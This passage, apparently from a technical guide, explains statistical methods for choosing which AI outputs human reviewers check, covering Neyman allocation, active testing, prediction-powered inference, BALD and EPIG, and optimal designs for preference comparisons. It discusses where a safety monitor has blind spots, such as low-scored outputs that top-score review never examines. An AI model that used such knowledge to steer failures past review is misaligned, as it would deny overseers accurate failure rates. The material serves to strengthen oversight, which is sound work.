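The weights work because they exactly offset the chances of selection. A failure with an inclusion probability of 1 in 19 is sampled one time in 19 and counts as 19 failures when it is, so on average it counts as one.

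The weights can correct most of the error in the earlier estimate of 16%, which came from reviewing the whole high group and a random 100 outputs from the middle group. Each of the 30 failures from the high group counts once and each of the two from the middle group counts 19 times, which gives a total of 68 failures, or 0.68% of the pool.

The true number of failures is 76. The estimate misses eight because they are in the low group, whose outputs had no chance of review, and weighting the reviewed outputs can't correct for that. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the estimate is too low, on average, by the number of failures among the excluded outputs divided by the size of the pool. If the monitor consistently missed some kind of failure and 10% of the low group were failures, the true rate would be 8.7%, but the overseer would still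 report 0.68%.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest a remedy that works with any selection rule. For each review, the overseer has a small probability of picking an output uniformly at random, and otherwise follows their preferred rule. Every output then has a nonzero chance of review that the overseer can calculate.

### Neyman's rule

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of reviews between groups to get the most precise estimate. Suppose group *h* contains *N*ₕ outputs, a share *W*ₕ of the pool, and the overseer reviews a random *n*ₕ of them. Let *σ*ₕ be the standard deviation of the verdicts in the group. For yes-or-no verdicts with failure rate *p*ₕ, it equals √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

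Σ *W*ₕ² *σ*ₕ² / *n*ₕ.

One more review in group *h* lowers this sum by about *W*ₕ²*σ*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². If the reduction were larger in one group than in another, the overseer could improve the estimate by moving a review to the first group from the second. At the best allocation there is nothing to gain from any such move, so the reduction is the same in every group. That requires *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ/*n*ₕ to be the same in every group too, which gives Neyman's rule:

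*n*ₕ ∝ *N*ₕ*σ*ₕ.

Each group gets reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation.

| Group | Outputs | Standard deviation | Outputs × standard deviation | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0.458 | 46 | 16 |
| Middle | 1,900 | 0.140 | 266 | 94 |
| Low | 8,000 | 0.032 | 253 | 90 |

The high group has the most variable verdicts but is so small that it needs only 16 reviews. The standard error falls from 0.61 to 0.40 percentage points. It would take about 470 reviews to reach 0.40 with uniform sampling. Most of the improvement comes from using the standard deviations to divide the reviews. If the overseer divided them by group size alone, giving the groups 2, 38 and 160, the standard error would be 0.58.

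When reviews take longer in some groups than in others, the overseer should compare the reduction in variance per hour instead of per review. If a review in group *h* takes time *c*ₕ, the rule becomes *n*ₕ ∝ *N*ₕ*σ*ₕ/√*c*ₕ. Suppose reviews in the high group take four times as long as the rest, and the overseer has time for 200 ordinary reviews. The high group would then get seven or eight reviews, the middle group about 87, and the low group about 83.

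Neyman's rule depends on the groups' failure rates, which the overseer doesn't know, but they can use rough figures from earlier reviews or from a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller model to help estimate how well a language model does on a benchmark. They have the smaller model answer every question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers vary in meaning. They then guess each group's standard deviation from how often the smaller model's answers to the same question agree. They prove that the final estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any allocation that gives every group at least one review. Bad guesses therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

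Liu and colleagues also add 0.75 to each guessed standard deviation, so that groups that look easy still get enough labels. Because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no verdict can't exceed 0.5, no output is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as any other. This may reduce precision only slightly on benchmarks, where wrong answers are common. In the running example, it would give the groups about 3, 42 and 155 reviews and a standard error of 0.53, losing about 60% of the gain from Neyman's rule.

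### Measuring against catching

The table compares four ways to divide the reviews. The one that gives the most accurate estimate of the failure rate finds only about seven failures, compared with 32 for top-score review. The typical error is the square root of the average squared distance from the true rate, so it includes any bias and equals the standard error when the estimate is unbiased.

| Method | Reviews in high, middle and low groups | Failures found | Typical error (percentage points) |
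|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2, 38, 160 on average | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| Neyman | 16, 94, 90 | 6.8 | 0.40 |
| Top-score with a check on the low group | 100, 80, 20 | 31.6 | 0.64 |
| Top-score, weighted | 100, 100, 0 | 32 | 0.28 |

Top-score review has the smallest error of the four, even with its bias. It measures the high group exactly, and the low group contains so few failures that ignoring them lowers the estimate by only 0.08 points. But the overseer can't learn from top-score reviews that the low group has so few failures. If 10% of the low group were failures, the 90 reviews that Neyman allocation assigns there would find about nine of them, while top-score review would find none.

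Moving 20 reviews to the low group gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error nearly as small as under uniform sampling, and the overseer still catches almost 32 failures. But the standard error is misleading here because the errors are so lopsided. On 98% of days, the overseer finds no failures in those 20 reviews, and the estimate averages about 0.68%. On the other 2%, the overseer finds a failure that counts as 400, and the estimate jumps by four percentage points. An error bar calculated from a typical day's verdicts would be far too narrow. Averaging the estimates over several months would solve this, but a single day's estimate shouldn't be the basis for a decision.

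### Active testing and LURE

Active testing replaces fixed groups with a separate probability of drawing each output, and these probabilities can change after every verdict. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Active Testing* (2021) to measure a model's average loss with few labels. Loss is a number for how bad an output is. In the running example, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other output, so the average loss is the failure rate. A surrogate model first predicts the loss of every output. The overseer then draws one output at random, with higher probabilities for outputs with higher predicted loss, and reviews it. They can retrain the surrogate on the new verdict before drawing the next output from those that remain.

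Because the probabilities change with each draw and a reviewed output leaves the pool, the overseer needs a more complicated weight than one over the inclusion probability. Farquhar and colleagues derived one for their levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). They start from an estimate that the overseer could make after any single draw. The overseer divides the new verdict (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) by the probability of that draw to estimate the number of failures among the outputs that were unreviewed before it. Adding the number of failures found in earlier reviews and dividing by the original size of the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

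A plain average of these estimates would give early verdicts more weight than late ones, even if every draw were uniform. LURE levels the weights, so that a verdict's expected weight is 1 wherever it falls in the sequence. If *M* is the total number of reviews, ℓₘ the loss found in the *m*-th review and *q*ₘ the probability with which the overseer drew that output, then

LURE = (1/*M*) Σ *v*ₘℓₘ, where *v*ₘ = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1].

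Under uniform sampling, *q*ₘ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1), so every weight is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. In the running example, an output drawn with ten times the uniform probability gets a weight of about 0.1, and one drawn with a tenth of the uniform probability gets a weight of about 10.

LURE is unbiased if every unreviewed output could be picked at every draw, the overseer knows the probabilities, and those probabilities don't depend on verdicts not yet given. The estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, but the surrogate's mistakes make it less precise, because a failure with a low predicted probability gets a large weight in the average. Liu and colleagues chose groups over LURE for this reason.

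The precision of LURE also depends on how the overseer turns the surrogate's predictions into probabilities. If the overseer knew the actual losses, sampling in proportion to them would be ideal. Kossen and colleagues therefore sample in proportion to the expected loss, which for a yes-or-no verdict is the predicted failure probability *p*. This works badly when failures are rare. If the predictions matched the true rates in the running example, the overseer would make about 79 draws from the high group, 100 from the middle and only 21 from the low. Ignoring the small effect of not being able to draw an output twice, the standard error would be 0.61, the same as with uniform sampling.

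*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains that sampling in proportion to *p* goes wrong because the variance of the estimate depends on the squares of the losses. The overseer should instead sample in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its expected square is also *p*, and the sampling rate should be proportional to √*p*. An output with a 30% chance of failure is then 17 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 0.1% chance, instead of 300 times. The standard error falls to 0.40, the same as with Neyman's rule. The two rules are nearly the same for rare failures, because √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is close to √*p* when *p* is small.

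Error bars for active testing came later than the method. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted verdicts. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. The resampling treats the draws as independent, although each depends on the ones before it, so the method has no theoretical guarantee. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues have since derived intervals for LURE that are valid in large samples. These intervals require every remaining output's chance of being drawn next to be at least a fixed fraction of its chance under uniform sampling, which is stricter than requiring a nonzero chance. Mixing in some uniform draws satisfies this condition.

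### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far use AI predictions only to decide what to review. Prediction-powered inference also puts the predictions into the estimate. A cheap AI rater judges every output in the pool, people review a random sample, and the overseer uses the differences between the two to correct the AI's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for a mean as

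estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

Here *f* is the AI's rating and *y* is the human verdict. The first sum covers all *N* outputs and the second covers the *n* reviewed ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

Suppose an AI rater accepts or rejects every output in the day's pool, and it rejects 157 of them, or 1.57%. People then check a random sample of 200 outputs. They accept three that the AI rejected and reject one that it accepted. The AI therefore rejected two more outputs in the sample than people did, which is one percentage point too many. Subtracting that from 1.57% gives a corrected estimate of 0.57%.

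The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(*σ*²(*f* − *y*)/*n* + *σ*²(*f*)/*N*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The second term applies when the pool is itself a sample from a longer stream of outputs, and it drops out if the overseer wants only the rate for that day. The first term depends on how much the AI and the reviewers differ, so a more accurate rater gives a narrower interval.

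The rater can be inaccurate or consistently biased and the method will still be valid. But the reviewed outputs must be a random sample of the same kind of outputs as the rest, and the overseer must not have trained the rater on the verdicts used to correct it. A rater trained on the same 200 reviews would match those verdicts unusually well, so the correction would be too small.

An inaccurate rater can make the estimate less precise than human verdicts alone. Suppose the rater correctly rejects 57 of the 76 failures. If it also wrongly rejects 20 acceptable outputs, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for human verdicts alone. If it wrongly rejects 100, the standard error is 0.77. This second rater judges 98.8% of outputs correctly, but it makes 119 mistakes, which is more than the 76 failures the overseer wants to count.

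*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's ratings by a number λ in both sums. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. The overseer estimates the best λ from the data, and in large samples the result is at least as precise as at either extreme. For the rater with 100 false alarms, the best λ is about 0.36 and the standard error is 0.53, so even this rater is useful.

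The usual interval can fail when disagreements are rare. The better of the two raters disagrees with reviewers on only 39 outputs in 10,000. On about 45% of days, a random sample of 200 would include none of them, and the formula would give a sampling error of zero for that day's rate. The overseer can avoid this false certainty by using a method that doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide such methods, but these give wider intervals.

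### Reviewing where the AI rater is likely to be wrong

An overseer can combine the AI's ratings with unequal sampling. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) starts with the AI's rating for each output. If a person also reviews the output, the method subtracts the AI's rating from the person's verdict, divides the difference by the probability of review, and adds the result to the rating. The average over all outputs is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

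In this method, the overseer should review the outputs on which the AI rater is most likely to be wrong, which may not be the most suspicious ones. The best probability of reviewing an output is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the rating and the verdict, up to a maximum of 1. The rater with 20 false alarms is wrong on 26% of the 77 outputs it rejects and 0.19% of those it accepts, so a rejected output should be about 12 times as likely to be reviewed. The overseer would then review about 17 of the 77 rejected outputs and 183 of the rest, which lowers the standard error from 0.44 to 0.33. If the rater were certain to be right about an output it rejected, checking that output would tell the overseer nothing about the failure rate, although they might still want to block the output.

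The same paper shows how to divide a budget when AI ratings also cost money. If the overseer reviews rated outputs at a uniform rate, the best rate is

√[(*c*ᴬ/*c*ᴴ) × *D*/(*V* − *D*)],

where *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴴ are the costs of an AI rating and a human review, *D* is the average squared difference between the two and *V* is the variance of the human verdicts. If a rating by the better rater costs a thousandth as much as a review, the overseer should review about one in every 31 outputs that it rates. If *D* is almost as large as *V* or larger, the formula no longer applies and the overseer should rely on people alone. The rater with 100 false alarms fails this test. The calculation assumes the original method, without the adjustable weight that makes such a rater useful.

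Two methods from 2026 extend this to draws that adapt to earlier verdicts. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply LURE to what remains of each loss after subtracting a multiple of the AI's prediction. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the overseer retrain the AI rater on each verdict to improve its later ratings. Each verdict corrects only the ratings the AI gave before being trained on it, so the retraining doesn't affect that correction. As with LURE, the probabilities can depend only on past verdicts, and each remaining output must keep a minimum chance of being drawn. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, although Wu and colleagues found that the extra adaptation sometimes reduced precision.

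Reviewers can also give verdicts that are cheaper than a full judgement. In the method from *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer either makes a full judgement or says which of two AI ratings is closer to the truth. The comparisons are worth buying if they add enough information for their price. But if full judgements are a negligible share of the data, the estimate doesn't converge to the true value, however many comparisons the overseer collects.

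## Reviewing the cases that teach the most

Bayesian experimental design selects the reviews that should reduce the overseer's uncertainty the most. Neyman's rule and active testing also reduce uncertainty, but only about the average failure rate. With experimental design, the overseer can choose any unknown to investigate, such as which kinds of task the model fails at or which of two explanations for its failures is right. Reviewing a few well-chosen outputs can then improve predictions about thousands of unreviewed ones.

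Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that researchers should judge a planned experiment by how much it would reduce entropy on average. In a 1995 review, Kathryn Chaloner and Isabella Verdinelli treated this idea as one case of a more general method, in which researchers state how useful each possible result would be, average over everything uncertain, and run the experiment with the highest average. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) notes that such criteria were mostly too hard to compute half a century ago, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how newer algorithms have removed many of the computational obstacles. In AI oversight, each review is a small experiment in which the overseer chooses the output and the verdict is the result.

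### Expected information gain

Let *u* be the unknown and *y* the verdict on a candidate output. The expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the overseer's prior minus the average entropy of the posterior:

EIG = H(*u*) − E[H(*u* | *y*)].

The average covers both possible verdicts, weighted by how likely the overseer thinks each one is.

Suppose the overseer has two equally likely hypotheses about why a model has been failing, so the prior entropy is 1 bit. A certain output has a 90% chance of being a failure under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second. If the reviewer rejects the output, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%, and if the reviewer accepts it, the probability falls to 10%. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the review yields 0.53 bits of information. If both hypotheses instead gave the output a 50% chance of failure,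 neither verdict would change their probabilities, and the review would yield no information.

The same quantity has a second formula. The joint entropy of the unknown and the verdict is H(*u*) + E[H(*y* | *u*)], and it is also H(*y*) + E[H(*u* | *y*)], because the total doesn't depend on which of the two the overseer learns first. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

EIG = H(*y*) − E[H(*y* | *u*)].

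This is the mutual information between the verdict and the unknown. It equals the uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that would remain if the overseer knew the unknown. For this output, as for output C earlier, that is 1 bit minus 0.47, or 0.53 bits again. This formula is often easier to use because a verdict has only two possible values, while the unknown may have thousands of dimensions.

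The expected information gain is never negative, but a single verdict can increase uncertainty. If the overseer starts 95% sure of the hypothesis that predicts a 10% chance of failure, a rejection raises the entropy from 0.29 to 0.91 bits. But the overseer expects a rejection only 14% of the time, and an acceptance lowers the entropy to 0.05 bits, so the review yields 0.12 bits on average.

### New and familiar tasks

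More often, the overseer is unsure about a failure rate, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Statisticians usually describe such beliefs with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and represents as much evidence as *a* failures and *b* acceptable outputs.

For a new type of task, the overseer might use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every failure rate is equally likely. The first verdict then has an entropy of 1 bit. An average of 0.72 bits would remain even if the overseer knew the exact rate, so the review yields 0.28 bits of information about the rate. For a familiar type, the overseer might hold Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and results from starting with the uniform prior and reviewing 98 outputs without finding a failure. The next verdict has an entropy of 0.081 bits, of which an average of 0.075 would remain if the rate were known,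 so the review yields 0.006 bits. The overseer learns about 46 times as much from the first review of the new type.

The gain falls quickly as reviews accumulate. The second review of the new type yields 0.20 bits, whatever the first verdict was. After ten reviews without a failure, the next yields 0.05. An overseer who follows the rule therefore reviews many cases of a new type at first and then moves on, and needs no preset quota to do so.

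### Choosing the unknown

The expected information gain is defined only once the overseer chooses what to learn about, and different choices can lead to completely different reviews. In an example from Huan and colleagues, a pollutant spreads from an unknown source, and researchers can place one sensor. The best position for locating the source is very different from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a particular point.

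The table applies four choices of unknown to the day's 10,000 outputs.

| Unknown | Reviews in high, middle and low groups | Failures found on average |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on each of today's outputs | 100, 100, 0 | 32 |
| The failure rate of each group | About 67 each | 21.5 |
| The failure rate of the whole pool | About 16, 94, 90 | 6.8 |
| Whether 0.1% or 10% of the low group are failures | 0, 0, 200 | 0.2 |

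If the overseer wants to learn today's verdicts, and outputs fail independently at known rates, each review removes only the uncertainty about that output's verdict. The overseer should therefore review the outputs whose verdicts are most uncertain. In the example, these are the same 200 outputs that top-score review selects, because no output has more than a 50% chance of failure.

If the overseer wants to learn each group's failure rate and starts with equally vague beliefs about all three, the reviews divide roughly evenly, because the gain from another review depends mainly on how many the group has already had and hardly at all on the group's size or failure rate. If the overseer wants to learn the failure rate of the whole pool, group size matters again. With enough reviews, the overseer's belief about that rate is approximately bell-shaped, so reducing its entropy means reducing its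 variance, and Neyman's rule again gives the best allocation.

In the last row, the overseer has a single question, about a blind spot in the monitor, and can answer it only by reviewing the low group. If 10% of that group were failures, the first 50 reviews would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, so most of the remaining 150 would add very little information. An overseer with such a narrow question should add another unknown after answering it.

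The overseer can also exclude some unknown quantities from what the reviews are meant to measure. A model of verdicts may need to include how strict each reviewer is, but an overseer who cares only about the AI model doesn't want to use reviews to learn that. Statisticians call such quantities nuisance parameters. The calculation averages over them and counts only information about the quantities of interest.

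### BALD and odd cases

Machine-learning researchers usually take the unknown to be the parameters of a surrogate model, which here would predict reviewers' verdicts. They call the resulting score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Many parameter settings may fit the verdicts collected so far. BALD is high for an output if these settings give confident but conflicting predictions about it. It is low if they all give the output a 50% chance of failure, as they might for a tasteless joke that divides reviewers. BALD therefore measures the part of the uncertainty that comes from the overseer's ignorance.

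However, information about the parameters may be useless for the predictions the overseer needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. Someone wants to predict a smooth but otherwise unknown curve between 0 and 1, and measures it at widely spaced points far outside that interval. Because the points are so far apart, each measurement provides new information about the curve. As the number of points and the spacing between them increase, the total information grows without limit, but the information about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

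BALD favours such distant measurements because a flexible surrogate is usually least certain about outputs unlike any it has seen. In an AI company's logs, these might be corrupted transcripts, test messages full of random characters or outputs from a rarely used tool. A larger pool makes the problem worse by adding more outliers to choose from. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, point out that this can happen even when the pool matches the cases of interest, because BALD doesn't account for how common each kind of input is. In a simulation by Bickford Smith and colleagues with 100,000 candidates, BALD kept choosing points at the edges and led to much worse predictions than random choice.

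The overseer could try to remove irrelevant outputs first, but would have to know which ones were irrelevant before reviewing any. An unusual output may also share important features with common ones, in which case the verdict on it would be useful.

### EPIG and the outputs that matter

The expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead measures how much a verdict should reduce uncertainty about the verdict on another output, drawn at random from those the overseer cares about. If *y*\* is the verdict on that target output, then

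EPIG = E[H(*y*\*) − H(*y*\* | *y*)],

where the average covers the possible target outputs and both verdicts. David MacKay introduced the measure in 1992 under another name, and Kirsch and colleagues revived it.

Suppose one output in 10,000 comes from an obsolete file converter, and the overseer thinks its failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The overseer also sees a 50% chance that an update has raised the middle group's failure rate from 2% to 20%. Under BALD, reviewing a converter output scores 0.53 bits and reviewing a middle-group output scores 0.07, so the overseer would review the converter output first. For EPIG, the overseer uses tomorrow's outputs as the targets. A verdict on a converter output provides 0.32 bits about the next one, but only one output in 10,000 comes from the converter, so the score is 0.00003 bits. A verdict in the middle group provides only 0.004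 bits about another output there, but 19% of outputs are in that group, so the score is 0.0008 bits, about 25 times the converter's.

The targets don't have to be outputs that people can review. For example, if privacy rules prevent reviewers from reading some customers' conversations but allow the surrogate to process them, the overseer can use those conversations as targets and review the permitted outputs that reveal most about them. If the overseer has no better description of the outputs of interest, they can draw targets from the pool itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well in their image tests. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and most of the pool was other digits.

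EPIG can err in the opposite direction by giving low scores to dangerous outputs that are rare. It would score advice on handling pathogens as low as the converted files if that advice were equally rare, because neither formula accounts for how dangerous an output is. The overseer can correct for this by deliberately making such outputs more common among the targets than they are in the pool.

### Batches and near-duplicates

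The simplest version of the rule updates the overseer's beliefs after every verdict. That is impractical with 200 reviews a day, which would take 13 to 20 people at the pace Singh and colleagues observed. The reviewers can't all wait for one another's verdicts, so the overseer has to choose many outputs at once.

Choosing the outputs with the highest individual scores can waste most of the batch. Suppose 200 outputs come from the same type of task, and the overseer's two hypotheses are that this type fails 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Each output would yield 0.53 bits if reviewed alone, so the scores add up to 106 bits. But the overseer has only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove, so after the first few reviews, the rest add almost no information.

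*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) scores a batch by the mutual information between all its verdicts, taken together, and the unknown. Suppose the overseer can review two of three outputs. Outputs 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, and each would yield 0.53 bits alone. Output 3 concerns a separate pair of hypotheses, with an 80% chance of failure under one and 20% under the other, and would yield 0.28 bits. Reviewing outputs 1 and 2 would yield 0.74 bits, because the second adds only 0.21. Reviewing outputs 1 and 3 would yield 0.81 bits.

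A pool of 10,000 outputs has too many possible batches of 200 to compare them all, so BatchBALD builds the batch greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring output, then repeatedly adds the one that would contribute the most new information, until the batch is full. This takes about two million comparisons in the running example. The resulting batch is guaranteed to provide at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. The guarantee holds because of diminishing returns, meaning that an output never adds more information to a batch than to a smaller part of it.

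In one test, Kirsch and colleagues copied every image in a set of handwritten digits twice and added slight noise. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores for each batch did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still worked well. Without the copies, the surrogate typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with BatchBALD and 250 with BALD.

Even the greedy method needs a lot of computation for large batches. Calculating an exact score for 200 reviews would mean going through about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns of verdicts. Kirsch and colleagues calculated the score exactly for only about the first four images in a batch, then used a random sample of patterns. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that needs less computation for larger batches. EPIG is harder still to extend to batches,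 so Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal proposed a compromise that starts from BALD and subtracts any information that would remain unknown even after someone labelled a whole set of target cases.

An overseer can also limit the waste by splitting the day's reviews into rounds. Four rounds of 50 would allow three updates, so the afternoon's choices would reflect what reviewers found in the morning.

### From past verdicts to the next batch

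In practice, an overseer could apply the rule as follows:

1. The overseer describes each output with a list of numbers, such as an embedding of the text, the suspicion score, the type of task and the number of steps the agent took. They fit a surrogate to the outputs that people have already reviewed.
2. They draw posterior samples, which are different versions of the surrogate that are all plausible given the verdicts so far. Bickford Smith and colleagues did this in two ways. They treated each decision tree in a random forest as one version, and they ran a neural network 100 times with a random part of it switched off each time.
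3. Every version predicts the chance of failure for every output in the pool. From these predictions, the overseer calculates each output's BALD or EPIG score.
4. They assemble a batch greedily and send it to reviewers.
5. They add the new verdicts to the data, refit the surrogate and start again.

Suppose five versions of the surrogate put output A's chance of failure at 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, and output B's at 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 70%. Both average 30%, so an overseer who ranked outputs by suspicion would treat them alike. BALD is the entropy of the average prediction, 0.88 bits for both outputs, minus the average entropy of the five predictions. It comes to less than 0.001 bits for A and 0.30 bits for B. The versions agree that about 30% of outputs like A fail, but they disagree about B, so a verdict on B would help show which versions are wrong.

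Yes-or-no verdicts make this calculation much easier than in most experimental design problems. If a result can take any value on a continuous scale, calculating the expected information gain usually requires nesting one estimate inside another, which Rainforth and colleagues identify as a central computational difficulty. With only two possible verdicts, the overseer can calculate both cases. For 10,000 outputs and 100 versions of the surrogate, BALD uses a million predictions. EPIG also compares each output with a sample of targets, so with 1,000 targets it takes about a billion small calculations. The overseer can store and reuse the predictions for each output and target, so the surrogate doesn't have to make a billion predictions.

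Bayesian red teaming uses the same loop but scores candidates by expected improvement, so it searches for the worst replies. Expected information gain can also be high for an output that is probably acceptable, if the overseer would learn something by confirming that it is.

### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

With a simple enough surrogate, the overseer can plan all the reviews before seeing any verdicts. Suppose each review returns a numerical score, and the expected score is a weighted sum of *d* features of the output. The weights are unknown, and the random error in the score has the same variance, *σ*², for every output. If *x*ᵢ is the list of features of the *i*-th reviewed output, the reviews contribute to an information matrix

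*M* = Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ.

The matrix *M* depends on which outputs people review but not on the scores they give. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of *M*, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region around the estimated weights that should contain the true ones. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction error variance, *σ*²*x*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*x*, over all outputs *x* of interest.

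Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs achieve both the goal for the weights and the goal for the worst prediction, if the overseer can divide the reviews in any proportions. With *n* reviews, the worst prediction then has a variance of *dσ*²/*n*.

The running example shows why, assuming for now that the verdicts are equally noisy in all three groups. The only features are which group an output belongs to, so there are three weights, one for each group's failure rate. The determinant is the product of the three groups' review counts, which for a fixed total is largest when the counts are equal. The variance of each group's estimated rate is *σ*² divided by its review count, so equal counts also minimize the largest of the three variances. Each group then gets *n*/3 reviews, and its estimated rate has a variance of 3*σ*²/*n*, which matches the theorem.

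Given the verdicts' actual variances, splitting 200 reviews evenly across the groups would estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. This is better than the 0.61 of uniform sampling but slightly worse than the 0.40 of Neyman's rule, because an even split ignores group sizes.

D-optimality is a special case of expected information gain. If the surrogate is linear and both the prior and the noise are normally distributed, the gain is half the logarithm of the ratio of the prior covariance determinant to the posterior one. The reviews that are most informative about the weights are therefore those that shrink the ellipsoid most, with the prior counted as earlier evidence. Like BALD, D-optimal designs concentrate on extreme cases. The best way to fit a straight line, for example, is to take half of the measurements at each end. This works if the relationship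 is a straight line, because the two ends determine everything in between, but it is risky with flexible surrogates, where the extremes may reveal little about ordinary cases.

### Choosing comparisons for people to judge

AI researchers have applied these designs to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model that scores new answers. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

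*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the true rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and *z* is the difference between the two answers' features, one comparison adds *p*(1 − *p*)*zz*ᵀ to the information matrix. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that the most informative pairs have very different features but a result that is hard to predict.

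*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz to lists of answers that a person ranks together. Its algorithm finds the D-optimal share of rankings for each question, then draws questions at random in those proportions. On 2,000 questions from a public set of chatbot answers, it needed 150 rankings to order the answers as well as the closest competing method did with 500. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic data set, it needed 300 where the closest methods needed 1,000. But the researchers simulated the feedback with a preference model fitted to real rankings, so the simulated people behaved exactly as the algorithm assumed. The savings with real people could be smaller.

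The factor *p*(1 − *p*) depends on the rewards that the comparisons are meant to estimate, so Mukherjee and colleagues left it out of the design to fix the plan in advance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the factor and re-estimate the rewards after each comparison or batch, before choosing the next pair of answers and the person to judge it. In a simulation with 10,000 candidate pairs, one run took about 1,000 seconds when they updated after every comparison and 28 seconds when they updated after every batch of 50.

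They also prove that the most consistent judge isn't always the most informative. In their model, each judge has a consistency *β*, which multiplies the difference in rewards, and the information from a comparison is proportional to *β*²*p*(1 − *p*). If two answers differ in reward by 1, a judge with *β* = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time and provides 0.42 units of information. A judge with *β* = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time but provides only 0.17 units, because near-unanimous choices identify the better answer but reveal little about how much better it is. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the more consistent judge would be more informative.

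On real preference data from 14 groups of annotators, selecting both pairs and judges produced a reward model that chose slightly better answers. People had given those answers an average score of 69.7, compared with 68.4 when the method selected only the pairs. The researchers estimated each group's consistency from existing comparisons, which an overseer with a new team of reviewers wouldn't have.

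All these designs treat the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, but real reward models are large neural networks. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their 2026 survey that nobody has fully studied how well such local approximations work for these networks.

### What the rule finds and what it ignores

Experimental design is most useful when conditions change in a way the monitor wasn't built for. Suppose the developer releases a new tool, and 300 of the outputs in the low group now use it. The monitor gives them low scores, but 30% are failures. That is 90 failures a day, more than in the entire original pool, and top-score review would never reach them. A uniform random sample of 200 would include about six of these outputs. An overseer who treats the tool as a new type of task would find that the first review of it yields 0.28 bits, far more than a review of any familiar type. Ten reviews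 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure. The verdicts would also change the predictions for the other 290 outputs, so the overseer could move them to the front of the queue.

This depends on a person or the surrogate detecting that the new outputs are different. If the surrogate treats them as ordinary low-suspicion outputs, all its versions will predict that they are safe, and this rule won't select them for review either. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its model, and that simpler rules can work better when nobody can build an accurate one.

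Like top-score review, the rule gives most outputs no chance of review, so the overseer can't use its verdicts to get an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate without adding some uniform random draws. The overseer can estimate the rate from the surrogate instead, but any error in the surrogate carries over to that estimate.

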